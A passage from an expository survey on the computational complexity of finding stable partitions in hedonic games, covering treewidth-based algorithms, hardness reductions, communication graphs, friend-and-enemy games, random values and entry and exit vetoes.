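Connectedness matters for the fifth item. Suppose a coalition has members below the bag but none in it. The bag separates the players below it from the rest of the graph, so any player added later would be disconnected from the existing members. The coalition is therefore final, and its value to a player in the bag is fixed. That player may have thousands of such coalitions to choose from, but the algorithm needs to store only the best one for her.

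If coalitions don't have to be connected, any of these coalitions can still gain members. In the stalker game, for instance, the algorithm would have to remember how much each of the m coalitions with a member of B is worth to s so far.

When a player leaves the bag, all her neighbours have appeared, so the algorithm can check her against items 3 to 5 and discard the combination if she would want to move. It also discards the combination if her coalition still has members in the bag but she is not yet connected to any of them, because no later player can connect them. If she was the last member of her coalition in the bag, that coalition is finished, and the algorithm updates the fifth item for everyone who remains. Where two branches meet, the algorithm adds their totals, subtracts what both have counted, and merges their records of who is connected.

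The second item provides what Peters's faster algorithms lacked, because the record of who is connected to whom passes from bag to bag along a path of any length.

A bag of t + 1 players needs about t² totals, each between −nW and nW, so the running time is (nW)^O(t²). For fixed t, this is polynomial as long as the values are not too large, but it is far from practical. With 100 players, values from −10 to 10 and treewidth 2, a bag of three players can require twelve totals with 2,001 possible values each, or about 4 × 10^39 combinations.

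### Why the exponent must grow

Hanaka and Lampis also show that the treewidth must appear in the exponent. They reduce from Bin Packing, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into k bins of capacity C. We may assume that the sizes add up to kC, since otherwise we can add items of size 1 or answer "no".

The game has a player and a helper for each bin, and a player for each item. A bin player values her own helper at C and each item at minus its size. Every item values every bin player at 1, and all other values are zero.

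Items are not neighbours of one another, so in a connected partition an item is either alone or in a coalition with a bin player. In a stable partition no item is alone, because it would gain by joining a bin player. A bin player would leave a coalition whose items had a total size above C. A stable connected partition therefore packs all the items into at most k groups, each of total size at most C. Conversely, any such packing gives a stable partition in which every bin player has utility C − C = 0.

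For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 4 and two bins of capacity 9, one stable partition puts 3 and 6 with the first bin player and her helper, and 5 and 4 with the second bin player and hers. With two bins this is the Partition problem, and every edge of the graph has a bin player as an endpoint. Finding a connected Nash-stable partition is therefore weakly NP-hard even when the vertex cover number is 2. The size of the values matters on this graph, which has treewidth 2, although it did not on trees.

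With k bins, the vertex cover number is k, so the pathwidth is at most k. Jansen, Kratsch, Marx and Schlotter proved in 2013 that, under the ETH, no algorithm solves Bin Packing with n items in time f(k)·n^(o(k/log k)) for any computable function f, even when the sizes are small. Because the sizes are small, Hanaka and Lampis can remove large values from the game. For example, if a bin player values an item at −6, they replace that arc with six new players and have the bin player value each of them at −1. Each new player values the item at 1 and cares about nobody else, so all six join the item's coalition.

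It follows that, unless the ETH fails, no algorithm finds connected Nash-stable partitions in time f(p)·n^(o(p/log p)), even if every non-zero value is 1 or −1. Under the same assumption, the problem is therefore not FPT, although it is in XP for small values. The algorithm has t² in the exponent and the lower bound has only p/log p, and as far as the published results show, nobody has closed this gap.

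### Players with few neighbours

The previous section's lower bound for constant degree, which rules out a running time of p^(o(p))·n^O(1), also holds when every coalition must be connected. Hanaka and Lampis prove this by adding arcs of weight zero between players at distance two, as Peters did.

With these arcs, the new game has a connected Nash-stable partition exactly when the original game has any Nash-stable partition, so an algorithm for connected partitions can decide the general problem. When Δ is constant, the maximum degree stays constant and the pathwidth grows only by a constant factor. A fast algorithm for connected partitions would therefore contradict the earlier bound.

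The same step does not help on a star. All the leaves are at distance two from one another, so adding the arcs produces a complete graph, which has the largest possible treewidth. This is why the hardness of the general problem on stars does not carry over.

The other lower bound, which rules out time Δ^(o(Δ))·(nW)^O(1) at constant pathwidth, does not hold for connected partitions. Constant pathwidth implies constant treewidth, so the algorithm above takes time (nW)^O(1) no matter how many neighbours the players have. Hanaka and Lampis leave open how the best running time for connected partitions depends on t and Δ together.

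### When a separate graph shows who can communicate

So far, the same graph has represented the players' values and determined which coalitions are connected. Igarashi and Elkind use a separate communication graph to restrict which coalitions can form, and a player may value another player she has no link to in that graph. A player can join a coalition only if the enlarged coalition is connected in the communication graph.

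Their example is a parliament with a left-wing party, a centrist party and a right-wing party. The centre is linked to both other parties, which cannot form a coalition without it. The left values the centre at 1 and the right at −2. The centre values the left at 2 and the right at 0. The right values the centre at 2 and the left at 0.

No partition is Nash stable. If the left and centre agents are together, the right agent joins them. The left agent then has utility 1 − 2 = −1 and leaves, and the centre agent follows it. If all three are alone, the centre agent joins the left one, which starts the same cycle.

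The communication graph here is a star with the centre party in the middle, but the rule for stars from the start of this section does not apply. That rule would put both outer parties with the centre, since both like it. The resulting grand coalition would be Nash stable if the left party valued the right party at 0. But the left values the right at −2, and this value between two leaves makes the graph of values a triangle. A communication star only ensures that at most one coalition has more than one member. Deciding which leaves belong in that coalition can still be hard, so Igarashi and Elkind's hardness result for stars does not contradict the easy case.

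| Notion | Paths, any preferences | Stars, additive values | Stars, symmetric values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | polynomial | NP-complete | PLS-complete |
| Individually stable | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Core stable | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Paths are easy because they have few connected coalitions. A path of 100 players has 5,050 of them, while a star of 100 players has more than 6 × 10^29. Every connected coalition on a path is a run of consecutive players, and only the players at the ends of a run can join another coalition. For Nash stability, it is therefore enough to compare each run with the next one. A path of 1,000 players has about 167 million pairs of adjacent runs to check.

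Demange proved in 2004 that a game always has a core-stable partition if its communication graph has no cycles. But finding one is NP-hard even on a star where every two players are either friends, who value each other at 1, or enemies, who value each other at −n. Suppose the player in the middle is everybody's friend. Nobody accepts an enemy, so her coalition must be a clique of friends. If a larger clique existed, all its members would gain by forming it with her, so her coalition in a core-stable partition must contain a largest clique among the leaves. A Nash-stable partition is easy to find in the same game, because her coalition only has to be a clique that no other leaf can join, and we can build one by adding leaves one at a time.

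Individual stability is the exception in the table. Igarashi and Elkind show that every hedonic game whose communication graph has no cycles has an individually stable partition, whatever the preferences, and that an algorithm can find one using O(n⁴) comparisons. The algorithm chooses a root and works up towards it. Each player in turn picks her favourite option from staying alone and joining any child's coalition whose members accept her. Players just below the new coalition may then join it if they want to and all its members agree. Members can veto anyone who would make them worse off, so later steps harm nobody.

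In the parliament example, if the centre is the root, it picks the left, which accepts. The right then asks to join and the left refuses, which leaves a partition that is both individually stable and core stable. If the communication graph has a cycle, an individually stable partition may not exist. The ring of five players from the second section has none, even if each player can communicate only with her two neighbours.

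Igarashi and Elkind also considered a weaker veto, which only the members who know the newcomer can use. With additive values, the problem is then NP-complete on stars, as it is for Nash stability.

Players may not reach a stable partition by themselves, even when one exists. Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues (2024), in *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs*, let players make individually stable moves one at a time. If a departure disconnects a coalition, each connected piece becomes a separate coalition. If the graph is a tree, all values are non-negative, and players value only their neighbours, the moves always end. This can take exponentially many moves, but on a path it takes at most 2n².

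If players can also value people they have no link to, the moves may go on forever. Fanelli and colleagues give a tree with a hub T linked to three players, a₀, a₁ and a₂, each also linked to a partner of her own. Each aᵢ values her partner at 1 and the next of the three at 2, with a₀ following a₂, and all other values are zero. Suppose a₁ starts at the hub and the other two start with their partners. Player a₀ joins a₁ at the hub, but a₁ gets nothing from her and goes back to her own partner. Then a₂ joins a₀, who returns to her partner, and a₁ joins a₂, who does the same. After these six moves everyone is back where they started, although a coalition of all seven players would be stable.

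## Which restrictions on the values make stable partitions easy to find?

A Nash-stable partition is trivial to find when the values are all nonnegative or all nonpositive, but NP-hard to find when both signs occur, even if there are only two values, such as +1 and −1. Individually stable (IS) and contractually Nash-stable (CNS) partitions are much easier to find in such games because they always exist and the players reach one through their own moves.

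### Values of one sign

Putting everyone in one coalition is Nash stable when nobody gives a negative value, but it is of little use for dividing a social network into communities. That requires finding a non-trivial Nash-stable partition, which has at least two coalitions. Aziz and colleagues report that Olsen proved this problem NP-complete in 2009, even for symmetric non-negative values. In 2012, Olsen, Bækgaard and Tambo showed that it remains hard when every value is 0 or 1.

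Some games have such a partition. If two groups of three mutual friends are linked by one friendship, making each group a coalition gives such a partition, because each linked player has two friends in her own group and only one in the other. No such partition exists when all players value each other at 1, because a player in the smallest of several coalitions, with s members, has utility s − 1 and would get at least s by moving to another coalition.

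In the symmetric case, a fast algorithm can nearly solve the problem by dividing the players into two groups so that the total value between the groups is as small as possible. If both groups have at least two members, the partition is Nash stable, because moving a player who wanted to switch would make the total smaller, which is impossible. But the division with the smallest total may separate a single player from the others, and that player then wants to rejoin them.

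### Friends and enemies

In 2006, Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung introduced games in which each player divides the others into friends and enemies, as Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2022) recount in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*. With n players, there are two versions:

- In a friend-oriented game, a friend is worth n and an enemy −1, so one more friend outweighs any number of enemies.
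- In an enemy-oriented game, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n, so one enemy outweighs any number of friends.

Every player assigns a nonzero value to every other player, so the underlying graph is complete and the treewidth algorithms do not help. The useful graph is instead the friendship graph, which has an arc from each player to each of her friends.

In a game with five players, a and c are friends with each other and with both b and d, while b and d are enemies. Player e likes only a, and nobody likes e.

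| Version | Partition | Utilities of a, b, c, d, e | Core stable? | Nash stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-oriented | {a,b,c,d},{e} | 15, 9, 15, 9, 0 | yes | no: e joins and gets 2 |
| Friend-oriented | {a,b,c,d,e} | 14, 8, 14, 8, 2 | no: {a,b,c,d} blocks | yes |
| Enemy-oriented | {a,b,c,d},{e} | 3, −3, 3, −3, 0 | no: b blocks alone | no: b leaves |
| Enemy-oriented | {a,b,c},{d},{e} | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | yes | yes |

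The first row shows the general solution for the core of friend-oriented games. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of players who can all reach one another by following arcs. Here the components are {a,b,c,d} and {e}, because e can reach the others but they cannot reach e. The components always form a partition in the strict core, and an algorithm finds them in linear time.

To see why, suppose a group S blocks this partition. If we follow friendships inside S as far as they lead, we end in a set T whose members can all reach one another and have no friends in the rest of S. All of T lies in one component C, so a member of T has no friends in S that she didn't already have in C, and she agrees to join S only if she keeps all her friends from C. So no arc leads from T to the rest of C, and because C is strongly connected, T is all of C. Any other member of S would be an additional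 enemy for everyone in C, so S must equal C. But then nobody gains by moving to S, which contradicts the assumption that S blocks the partition.

Every partition in the strict core is also individually stable. In the example, e wants to join the others, but they refuse. If all friendships are mutual, nobody has a friend in another component, so the partition is also Nash stable. This stability can depend on a single player. *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (Igarashi, Ota et al., 2019) gives an example in which player b has two friends, a and c, who are enemies. All three can stay together, but if b drops out, a and c want to separate. The paper proves that a symmetric friend-oriented game has a partition that stays Nash stable after any k players drop out exactly when, in every component, either all members are friends with each other or each has at least k + 1 friends.

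### The clique problem in enemy-oriented games

In an enemy-oriented game, no player accepts a coalition that contains an enemy. Every coalition in a core-stable partition is therefore a clique of mutual friends, and each member's utility is the size of the clique minus one.

Such a partition always exists. A simple procedure builds one by repeatedly choosing a largest clique among the remaining players, making it a coalition, and removing its members. If a group S blocked the result, S would have to be a clique. When the procedure first removed a member of S, all of S was still available, so the clique it chose was at least as large as S, and that member would not gain by joining S.

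As in the game of friends and enemies on a communication star, any core-stable partition must contain a largest clique. Finding a core-stable partition is therefore NP-hard, because an algorithm that did so would also solve the NP-hard problem of finding a largest clique.

Zech and Bullinger point out that this hardness is unusual for hedonic games because it does not come from games without a stable partition. It also differs from the hardness of finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game, where solutions are easy to check, because even checking a partition here means looking for larger cliques.

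The strict core can even be empty. In the five-player game, {a,b,c} and {a,c,d} are both largest cliques, and every core-stable partition contains one of them. If the partition contains {a,b,c}, then d gains by forming {a,c,d} with a and c, who lose nothing. If it contains {a,c,d}, then b gains in the same way by forming {a,b,c}.

### Harder questions about friend-oriented games

A core-stable partition of a friend-oriented game is easy to find, but checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete. Chen and colleagues proved this, refuting Woeginger's conjecture that a fast method existed. The problem is hard even if the friendship graph is planar and each player has at most four neighbours. Players given a partition may therefore be unable to tell whether some of them would do better by forming their own coalition.

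The check is easier if the coalitions in the given partition are small. Chen and colleagues first look for a group in which every member would have more friends than now. To find one, they repeatedly delete any player with too few friends among those still present. Any players left at the end form such a group. If nobody is left, every blocking group includes a player who gains only by having fewer enemies. Her number of friends is unchanged, so the group must be smaller than her current coalition. If the largest coalition has κ members, it is then enough to check all groups of fewer than κ players.

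This takes polynomial time for each fixed κ, but the exponent grows with κ, and Chen and colleagues show that the problem is probably not FPT with κ alone as the parameter. It becomes FPT if the parameter also includes either the maximum degree of the friendship graph or f, the smallest number of arcs we must delete from that graph to remove all its directed cycles.

A friend-oriented game may have no Nash stable partition. The two-player chase, with values 2 and −1, is an example. Brandt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a friend-oriented game has a Nash stable partition is also NP-complete, and Chen and colleagues found exactly how many cycles are needed for the problem to be hard.

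In a Nash-stable partition, a player without friends is alone, and every other player has a friend in her coalition, since otherwise she would join one. If we follow friendships inside a coalition of two or more, we must therefore eventually go round in a cycle. Each such coalition needs a cycle of its own, so there can be at most f of them. For f ≤ 2, a simple algorithm finds the only possible arrangement:

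1. Leave every friendless player alone. If someone likes only friendless players, no partition is stable, because she would chase them.
2. Put all the other players together, unless one of them likes a friendless player and only one player who has friends.
3. Put any such player in a pair with that one friend, since a third member would make her prefer to join the friendless player. Then put the remaining players together and check the result.

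With f = 3 the problem is already NP-hard, even if each player has at most five neighbours in the friendship graph.

### Neutral players

Chen and colleagues also study friend-oriented games in which a player can be neutral toward another, giving them a value of 0. For these games, they measure the degree and the number of arcs to delete in the combined graph of friends and enemies.

| Problem | Friends and enemies only | With neutral players |
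|---|---|---|
| Finding a core-stable partition | linear time | linear time |
| Checking core stability | coNP-complete, but polynomial if κ is fixed | coNP-complete even for κ = 3 |
| Individually stable partition | always exists | NP-complete to decide |
| Nash-stable partition | polynomial for f ≤ 2, NP-complete for f = 3 | always exists for f = 0, NP-complete for f = 1 |

The strongly connected components are still core stable because adding neutral players to a component gives its members no reason to leave. But the members no longer have a reason to keep newcomers out, so the partition may not be individually stable. For example, if a likes b and b is neutral towards a, the components are {a} and {b}, and a can join b without harming anyone. Neutral players also make core stability harder to check. A player can now have fewer enemies in a larger group, so checking only small groups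 is no longer enough.

If players can be neutral towards each other, the graph of opinions may be acyclic. In that case, we can order the players so that each comes after everyone she has an opinion about, and let them choose in that order. Each joins the existing coalition she likes best, or stays alone if none is worth more than 0 to her. Players who arrive later do not affect her choice, because she is neutral towards all of them. The resulting partition is Nash stable, and the argument works for any values, not only friend-oriented ones. The problem becomes NP-complete if the graph is allowed even one cycle.

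Schierreich and Schlotter (2026) prove in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games: Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* that, under either orientation, even an individually rational partition is hard to find when the number of coalitions is fixed in advance.

### Games with only two values

Brandt and colleagues show that individually stable moves always end if the game has at most one distinct non-negative value. The same holds for contractually Nash-stable moves if the game has at most one distinct non-positive value. Friend-oriented games, enemy-oriented games and games with values +1 and −1 meet both conditions, as long as no player is neutral. In all these games, the players reach a stable partition from any starting partition in a polynomial number of moves.

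The argument for symmetric games does not apply because the total utility of all players does not always rise with every move. A player may leave a large coalition whose members value her and join a small one where she is only slightly better off. Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking coalition sizes.

With n players, the number of pairs who share a coalition always lies between 0 and n(n − 1)/2. Suppose a player leaves a coalition of s members, including herself, for one that has t members once she has joined. She loses s − 1 companions and gains t − 1, so the number of pairs changes by t − s. Over any sequence of moves, these changes must therefore add up to at least −n(n − 1)/2.

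Now let x be the only non-negative value, and let δ be the smallest gain a move can bring to the player who makes it. If nobody in the new coalition objects to her, all t − 1 of them value her at exactly x. Her s − 1 old companions lose at most x each. Total utility therefore changes by at least

δ + x(t − 1) − x(s − 1) = δ + x(t − s).

Over k moves, total utility must rise by at least kδ − x·n(n − 1)/2. Total utility has an upper limit, so the number of moves does too. With values +1 and −1, the limit is 5n(n − 1)/2 moves, or 24,750 for 100 players. The same proof works for contractually Nash-stable moves with the roles of the two coalitions reversed, since everyone in the old coalition gains when the player leaves and the new coalition's loss is limited.

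The argument fails if a second non-negative value is allowed. Suppose three players are arranged in a circle, and each values the next at 1 and the previous at 0. If players 1 and 2 are together, player 2 leaves to join player 3. Player 3 then leaves to join player 1, who leaves to join player 2, and the cycle repeats. No player objects to a newcomer, because no value is negative. The partition with all three together is individually stable, but the players may never reach it.

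### Nash stability with two values

Brandt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete even with only two values, for any pair of one positive and one negative value in which the negative one is at least as large in absolute value. Friend-oriented games do not meet this condition, so they need a separate proof. The complexity for other pairs of values is open.

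The reduction is again from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. With values +1 and −1, it works as follows:

- Each triple has four players who all like one another: one for each of its elements, and a fourth.
- An element that is in k triples also has k − 1 "absorbers". These and the k players for the same element like each other.
- One further player dislikes everybody, but all the absorbers like her.

All other values are −1. The player who dislikes everybody must be alone, so each absorber will join her unless he already has a utility of at least 1. He can get this only from players for his own element, and only if the absorbers share their coalitions with as many of these players as there are absorbers. The absorbers of an element therefore share coalitions with all but one of its k players.

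If they occupy some but not all of a triple's three element players, the unoccupied ones are together, and an occupied one has utility 1 but would get at least 2 by rejoining them. So in a stable partition, each triple is either complete or fully occupied. Each element has exactly one unoccupied player, so the complete triples form an exact cover.

For the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the game has 16 players. Elements 3, 4 and 5 are each in two triples and have one absorber each. In the stable partition, these absorbers pair up with three of the players of {3,4,5}, the fourth is alone, and the other two triples stay complete. The fourth player likes one member of each pair and dislikes the absorber, so joining a pair would give her 1 − 1 = 0. The proof needs the condition on the size of the negative value here, because she would join if an enemy counted for less than a friend.

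### Random values

These hard games are carefully constructed, so we cannot infer from them whether a typical game has a stable partition. In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) draw every value independently from the same distribution and study what happens as the number of players grows.

If the values are uniformly distributed with a positive mean, putting all players in one coalition is almost certainly Nash stable, because each player's many values add up to a positive total. A contractually Nash-stable partition almost certainly exists for any distribution. If positive values can occur, every player in a large game almost certainly has someone who likes her and can stop her from leaving the coalition of all players. With 20 players and values between −1 and 1, some player lacks such a person in fewer than one in 25,000 games. But about half the players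 in these games have negative utility in that coalition and would rather be alone.

When values are drawn uniformly from the interval from −1 to 1, so that neither sign dominates, Bullinger and Kraiczy conclude that the probability of a Nash-stable partition tends to zero.

We can see why by counting partitions into k coalitions of equal size, with at least two players in each. The chance that all k coalitions would give a player negative utility is 2^(−k). Otherwise, each is about equally likely to be her favourite, so she is content with probability at most (1 − 2^(−k))/k. The players' values are independent, so all n are content with probability at most ((1 − 2^(−k))/k)^n. There are at most k^n/k! such partitions. The expected number of stable ones is therefore at most

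(1 − 2^(−k))^n / k!.

The bound is low when k is small, because the numerator is tiny, and also when k is large, because the denominator is huge. With 100 players, it is highest at k = 5, where it is about 0.00035.

Bullinger and Kraiczy state that any given partition into k coalitions is stable with probability at most k^(−n), but this bound is too low for some partitions with coalitions of unequal sizes. For example, if one coalition has n − 2 members and the other two players are each alone, a member of the large coalition is content with probability close to 1/2, not 1/3. But there are only n(n − 1)/2 such partitions, so they add very little to the expected number of stable partitions.

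For individual stability the outcome is the opposite. Bullinger and Kraiczy give a polynomial-time algorithm that almost certainly finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable, and in which nobody would rather be alone:

1. Divide the players into 20 groups of nearly equal size. Within each group, form small cliques of players who all value each other at 1/2 or more. Each clique has about (log₂ n)/8 members.
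2. Merge cliques into larger coalitions, taking one from each group and avoiding combinations that would cost anyone much utility.
3. Add each leftover player to a different coalition where she has positive utility.

The cliques make their members happy, but they are too small to keep outsiders out. Each member objects to a given outsider with probability 1/2, so a whole clique accepts her with probability about n^(−1/8). With up to n² combinations of an outsider and a coalition, many unwanted moves would remain possible. After the cliques are merged, an outsider needs the acceptance of 19 cliques from groups other than her own. They all accept her with probability at most n^(−19/8), so across all n² combinations, the probability that anyone can join another coalition is at most n^(−3/8), which tends to zero.

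These guarantees hold only in the limit. The proof's lower bound on the utility of a clique member becomes positive only when n exceeds 16^10, or about a trillion players, so it gives no estimate of how often the algorithm succeeds in games of realistic size. The model also assumes that a's value for b is independent of b's value for a, so the results do not carry over to symmetric games.

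## What if the other members can veto a move?

If a player needs the consent of both the coalition she leaves and the one she joins, a stable partition always exists and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. If only one of the two coalitions has a veto, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete.

Members can veto only entry under individual stability (IS) and only exit under contractual Nash stability (CNS). Neither veto alone is enough to stop every cycle of moves. The ring of five players from the second section has no IS partition, and Sung and Dimitrov used it to prove the hardness result for IS.

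### A game with no contractually Nash-stable partition

CNS took longer to resolve. Sung and Dimitrov had found a four-player game without a CNS partition by 2007, but the complexity of the problem was unknown until Bullinger settled it in 2022.

In the four-player game, players 1, 2 and 3 each value player 4 at 1. Player 1 values player 2 at 0, player 2 values player 3 at 0, and player 3 values player 1 at 0. Every other value is −4. Nobody gives players 1, 2 or 3 a positive value, so no one can veto their leaving. No two of them can stay together, because one values the other at −4 and would leave. If player 4 is alone, any of them will join her.

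Suppose that player 1 is with player 4. Player 3 joins them, because she likes player 4 and is indifferent to player 1. Player 1 now has utility 1 − 4 = −3 and leaves. Player 2 then joins players 3 and 4, which makes player 3 leave, and so on. Player 4 dislikes all of them but can never leave, because whoever is with her values her and vetoes the move.

Bullinger's reduction is from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. It gives each element a copy of this game and adds some auxiliary copies. Each triple has three players, who can stabilize copies of the game in one of two ways:

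- Each of the three pairs up with player 4 in the copy for one of the triple's elements. Anyone else from that copy who joined would get 1 − 4 = −3.
- All three join player 4 in a single auxiliary copy. Anyone else from that copy who joined would get 1 − 12 = −11.

Additional players ensure that the three players for a triple can stabilize an auxiliary copy only by joining it together. There are as many auxiliary copies as triples that an exact cover would leave unused. Stabilizing all of them therefore leaves as many triples as an exact cover contains, and these can stabilize the copies for the elements only if they cover every element exactly once. For {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, there is one auxiliary copy, and the players for {3,4,5} join it.

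### Finding a partition when both coalitions have a veto

A move that neither the old nor the new coalition vetoes makes the mover better off and nobody worse off. Total utility therefore rises with each move, so the moves must end at a contractually individually stable (CIS) partition. Such a partition therefore always exists, but reaching one this way might take a very long time.

Aziz and colleagues proposed a faster method, which builds the coalitions directly:

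1. Choose any player who does not yet have a place, and add up her values for all the other unplaced players she likes. This is what she would get by founding a coalition with them.
2. Look at the existing coalitions whose members are all indifferent to her. If one of them is worth more to her than founding her own, she joins the best of them.
3. Otherwise, she founds a new coalition with all the unplaced players she likes.
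4. Add to her coalition any unplaced player whom at least one member likes and no member dislikes, until there are no more such players. Then return to step 1.

The argument for its correctness was that no player in the result both wants to move and is free to. Players who joined because someone liked them cannot leave, and players who chose their own coalition took the best one available.

Bullinger and colleagues found an error in this argument. A coalition that a player turned down may later gain members she likes. In their example, player a values b and d at −1. Player c values a at 3 and both b and d at 2. Player d values b at 1, and all other values are 0.

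Suppose the algorithm considers the players in alphabetical order. Players a and b like nobody, so each founds a coalition alone. Player c could get 3 by joining a, but only 2 by joining b or founding a coalition with d, so she joins a. Player d then joins b. The result is {a,c},{b,d}, where c has utility 3 but would get 4 by joining b and d. All the others are indifferent to c, so nobody vetoes the move.

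The repaired algorithm lets a player bring friends when she joins an existing coalition. Players who chose their own coalition are called decision makers, and only they can object. A player may join a coalition if none of its decision makers dislikes her. She may also bring any unplaced players she likes, as long as no decision maker there dislikes them. She compares these options with founding her own coalition and chooses the best.

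| Option for player c | Worth in the original algorithm | Worth in the repaired algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Found a coalition with d | 2 | 2 |
| Join a | 3 | 3, because a dislikes d |
| Join b | 2 | 4, because d can come too |

Player c now joins b and brings d, which gives the CIS partition {a},{b,c,d}.

To see why the repair works in general, suppose a decision maker x considers moving to another coalition C in the final partition. If a decision maker who was in C when x chose dislikes x, that member vetoes the move. Otherwise, x could have joined the members C had at that time and brought every unplaced friend whom C's decision makers would accept. Everyone who joined C later was unplaced then and acceptable to those decision makers, so C cannot now be worth more to x than that option was. The option x chose was at least as good, and her coalition has not become worse for her, since it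 admits nobody she dislikes. So x does not want to move. Any player who is not a decision maker came in as the friend of one, and that decision maker vetoes her leaving.

The algorithm processes each player at most once and compares at most n offers for her, so it runs in polynomial time. It does not ensure that the friends whom a decision maker brings in do at least as well as they would alone, so the result need not be individually rational. In the two-player chase, for example, it returns the pair if a chooses first.

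Finding a CIS partition is also much easier than finding one close to a given partition. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (Frank, Novaković and Romen, 2026) studies how to restore stability with as little reorganization as possible after players change their values, and shows that this problem is NP-complete for NS, IS, CNS and CIS.

### Rules for entry and exit in symmetric games

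In a symmetric game, the argument about total utility applies to every move that benefits the mover, so a stable partition exists whatever the vetoes. Gairing and Savani studied how hard it is to find one under different rules for entry and exit. Besides a veto, they considered two weaker rules:

- Under a voting rule, a fixed fraction of the members who are not indifferent to the player must support her move.
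- Under a sum rule, the members add up their values for her. She may enter if the total is at least zero, and leave if it is at most zero.

| Exit rule | No entry rule, or sum rule | Entry vote | Entry veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PLS-complete (NS) | PLS-complete | PLS-complete (IS) |
| Sum | PLS-complete | open | polynomial |
| Vote | open | polynomial for most majority thresholds | polynomial |
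| Veto | polynomial (CNS) | polynomial | polynomial (CIS) |

The sum rule for entry has no effect because, in a symmetric game, the members' total value for a newcomer equals the utility she would have with them. If that total were negative, she would rather be alone.

An exit veto makes the problem easy because friendship is mutual. When a player joins someone she likes, that person likes her too, so neither can ever leave. The only other move a player needs is to go off on her own, which she does at most once. The players therefore reach a stable partition in at most 2n moves, even if the entry rule is a veto or a vote. Without symmetry, the friend she joins may not like her back, and deciding whether a CNS partition exists is NP-complete.

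With an entry veto and some restriction on exit, the players can start from singletons. Nobody can join an enemy, so coalitions contain only friends and players who are indifferent to each other. A player who has joined a coalition cannot leave, because leaving requires at least one member to want her gone (or a total value of at most zero), so at most n moves are needed.

The sum rule for exit does not make the problem easier on its own. Under this rule, a player may leave only a coalition that gives her zero or negative utility. Gairing and Savani take a local Max-Cut game with whole-number weights, as in the third section, and add two supernodes. They choose each player's edges to the supernodes so that her utility is negative exactly when she prefers the other side. Suppose a player has two enemies, at −1 and −2. Her edge to each supernode is 1.75. With the second enemy her utility is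 −0.25, so the rule lets her switch to the first enemy's side, where it would be 0.75.

### Why individual stability is hard to find

The supernodes that force players into two coalitions are not enough to prove that finding an IS partition is hard, because with at most two coalitions the problem is easy. Gairing and Savani give the following algorithm:

1. Divide the players into two groups in any way. While some player has all her enemies in her own group, move her to the other group. Each step increases the number of enemy pairs on opposite sides, so this soon ends.
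2. Every player who has an enemy now faces one on the other side, who would veto her switching. Fix all these players where they are.
3. Place the remaining players, who have no enemies, so that the total weight of the edges between the two sides, leaving out those between fixed players, is as small as possible. A standard algorithm for minimum cuts does this in polynomial time.

None of the players placed in step 3 wants to switch, since switching would make the total weight between the sides even smaller.

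A hardness proof for IS therefore needs more coalitions, and it also has to deal with vetoes. In a party affiliation game, a player may join her enemy's side if she has enough friends there, but under IS the enemy would veto the move. Gairing and Savani replace the direct link between each pair of enemies with a small group of extra players, who normally keep both enemies from moving. If one of the two would gain by switching sides in the original game, the extra players let her move.

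If both enemies want to switch, the extra players release only one of them, so the proof needs each player to have at most one enemy. Suppose a, b and c were all enemies and all wanted to switch. The extra players for a and b might release a, those for b and c might release b, and those for c and a might release c. Each player would still be held by the extra players for another pair, so the partition would be individually stable even though all three wanted to move in the original game. If each player has at most one enemy, no other extra players can hold a player who has been released.

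Most of the proof shows that party affiliation games remain PLS-complete under this restriction. The reduction is from the problem of finding an input to a Boolean circuit where flipping any single bit does not increase the output, read as a binary number. The game contains two copies of the circuit. One holds the current input and computes a better input, which the other copy then adopts.

Every stable partition of the final game has exactly five coalitions. Gairing and Savani leave open how hard it is to find an IS partition when at most three or four coalitions are allowed. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* shows that if only the members who know a newcomer can veto her entry, the problem is PLS-complete even when the communication graph is a star.

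### When a vote is enough

Replacing the entry veto with a vote does not make the problem easier. If players can leave freely, finding a stable partition is PLS-complete for every entry threshold below 100 per cent. The proof again starts from games with at most one enemy per player. It gives each player with an enemy a set of followers, who go wherever she goes and slightly like her enemy. When the enemy wants to join her coalition, the followers vote in favour and outvote her.

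Votes on both entry and exit make the problem easy if both thresholds are at least one half and at least one is above one half. If both are above one half, a player who moves leaves more enemies than friends behind and joins more friends than enemies. Every move therefore increases the number of positive edges inside coalitions minus the number of negative ones. In a graph with m edges, this difference lies between −m and m, so there can be at most 2m moves, however large the weights are.

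If one threshold is exactly one half, a player with equal numbers of friends and enemies in its coalition may leave to be alone without changing the difference. Counting each edge of one sign as slightly more than one fixes this. When both thresholds are exactly one half, the complexity is open.

The other main gap in the table is the case where members vote only on whether a player may leave. The problem is PLS-complete without any exit rule and can be solved in polynomial time with a veto, but Gairing and Savani could not settle it for thresholds in between. This case is difficult because two friends in a coalition of their own can never leave each other, since the one who would be left behind casts the only vote and opposes the move. Supernodes therefore cannot force the players into a fixed number of coalitions.

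If the game allows at most k coalitions, for any k of two or more, the problem is PLS-complete for every exit threshold below 100 per cent. The proof adds sets of k players who strongly dislike each other, so each coalition gets one player from each set. The added players all slightly dislike the original players, and there are enough of them to let any original player leave. The case with no limit on the number of coalitions appears to remain open.

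### Can players reach a stable partition by themselves?

In games that are not symmetric, players may have no way of reaching a stable partition from where they start, even if one exists.

Zech and Bullinger construct games in which the players' moves must cycle. In one, seven players, numbered 1 to 7, sit in a ring, and two others, g and h, are indifferent to everyone. Each player in the ring values g, h and the two players just before her at 1, and the player three places before her at −3. All other values are 0. A player may leave a coalition if no other member values her positively, and enter one if at least half of the members who aren't indifferent to her want her.

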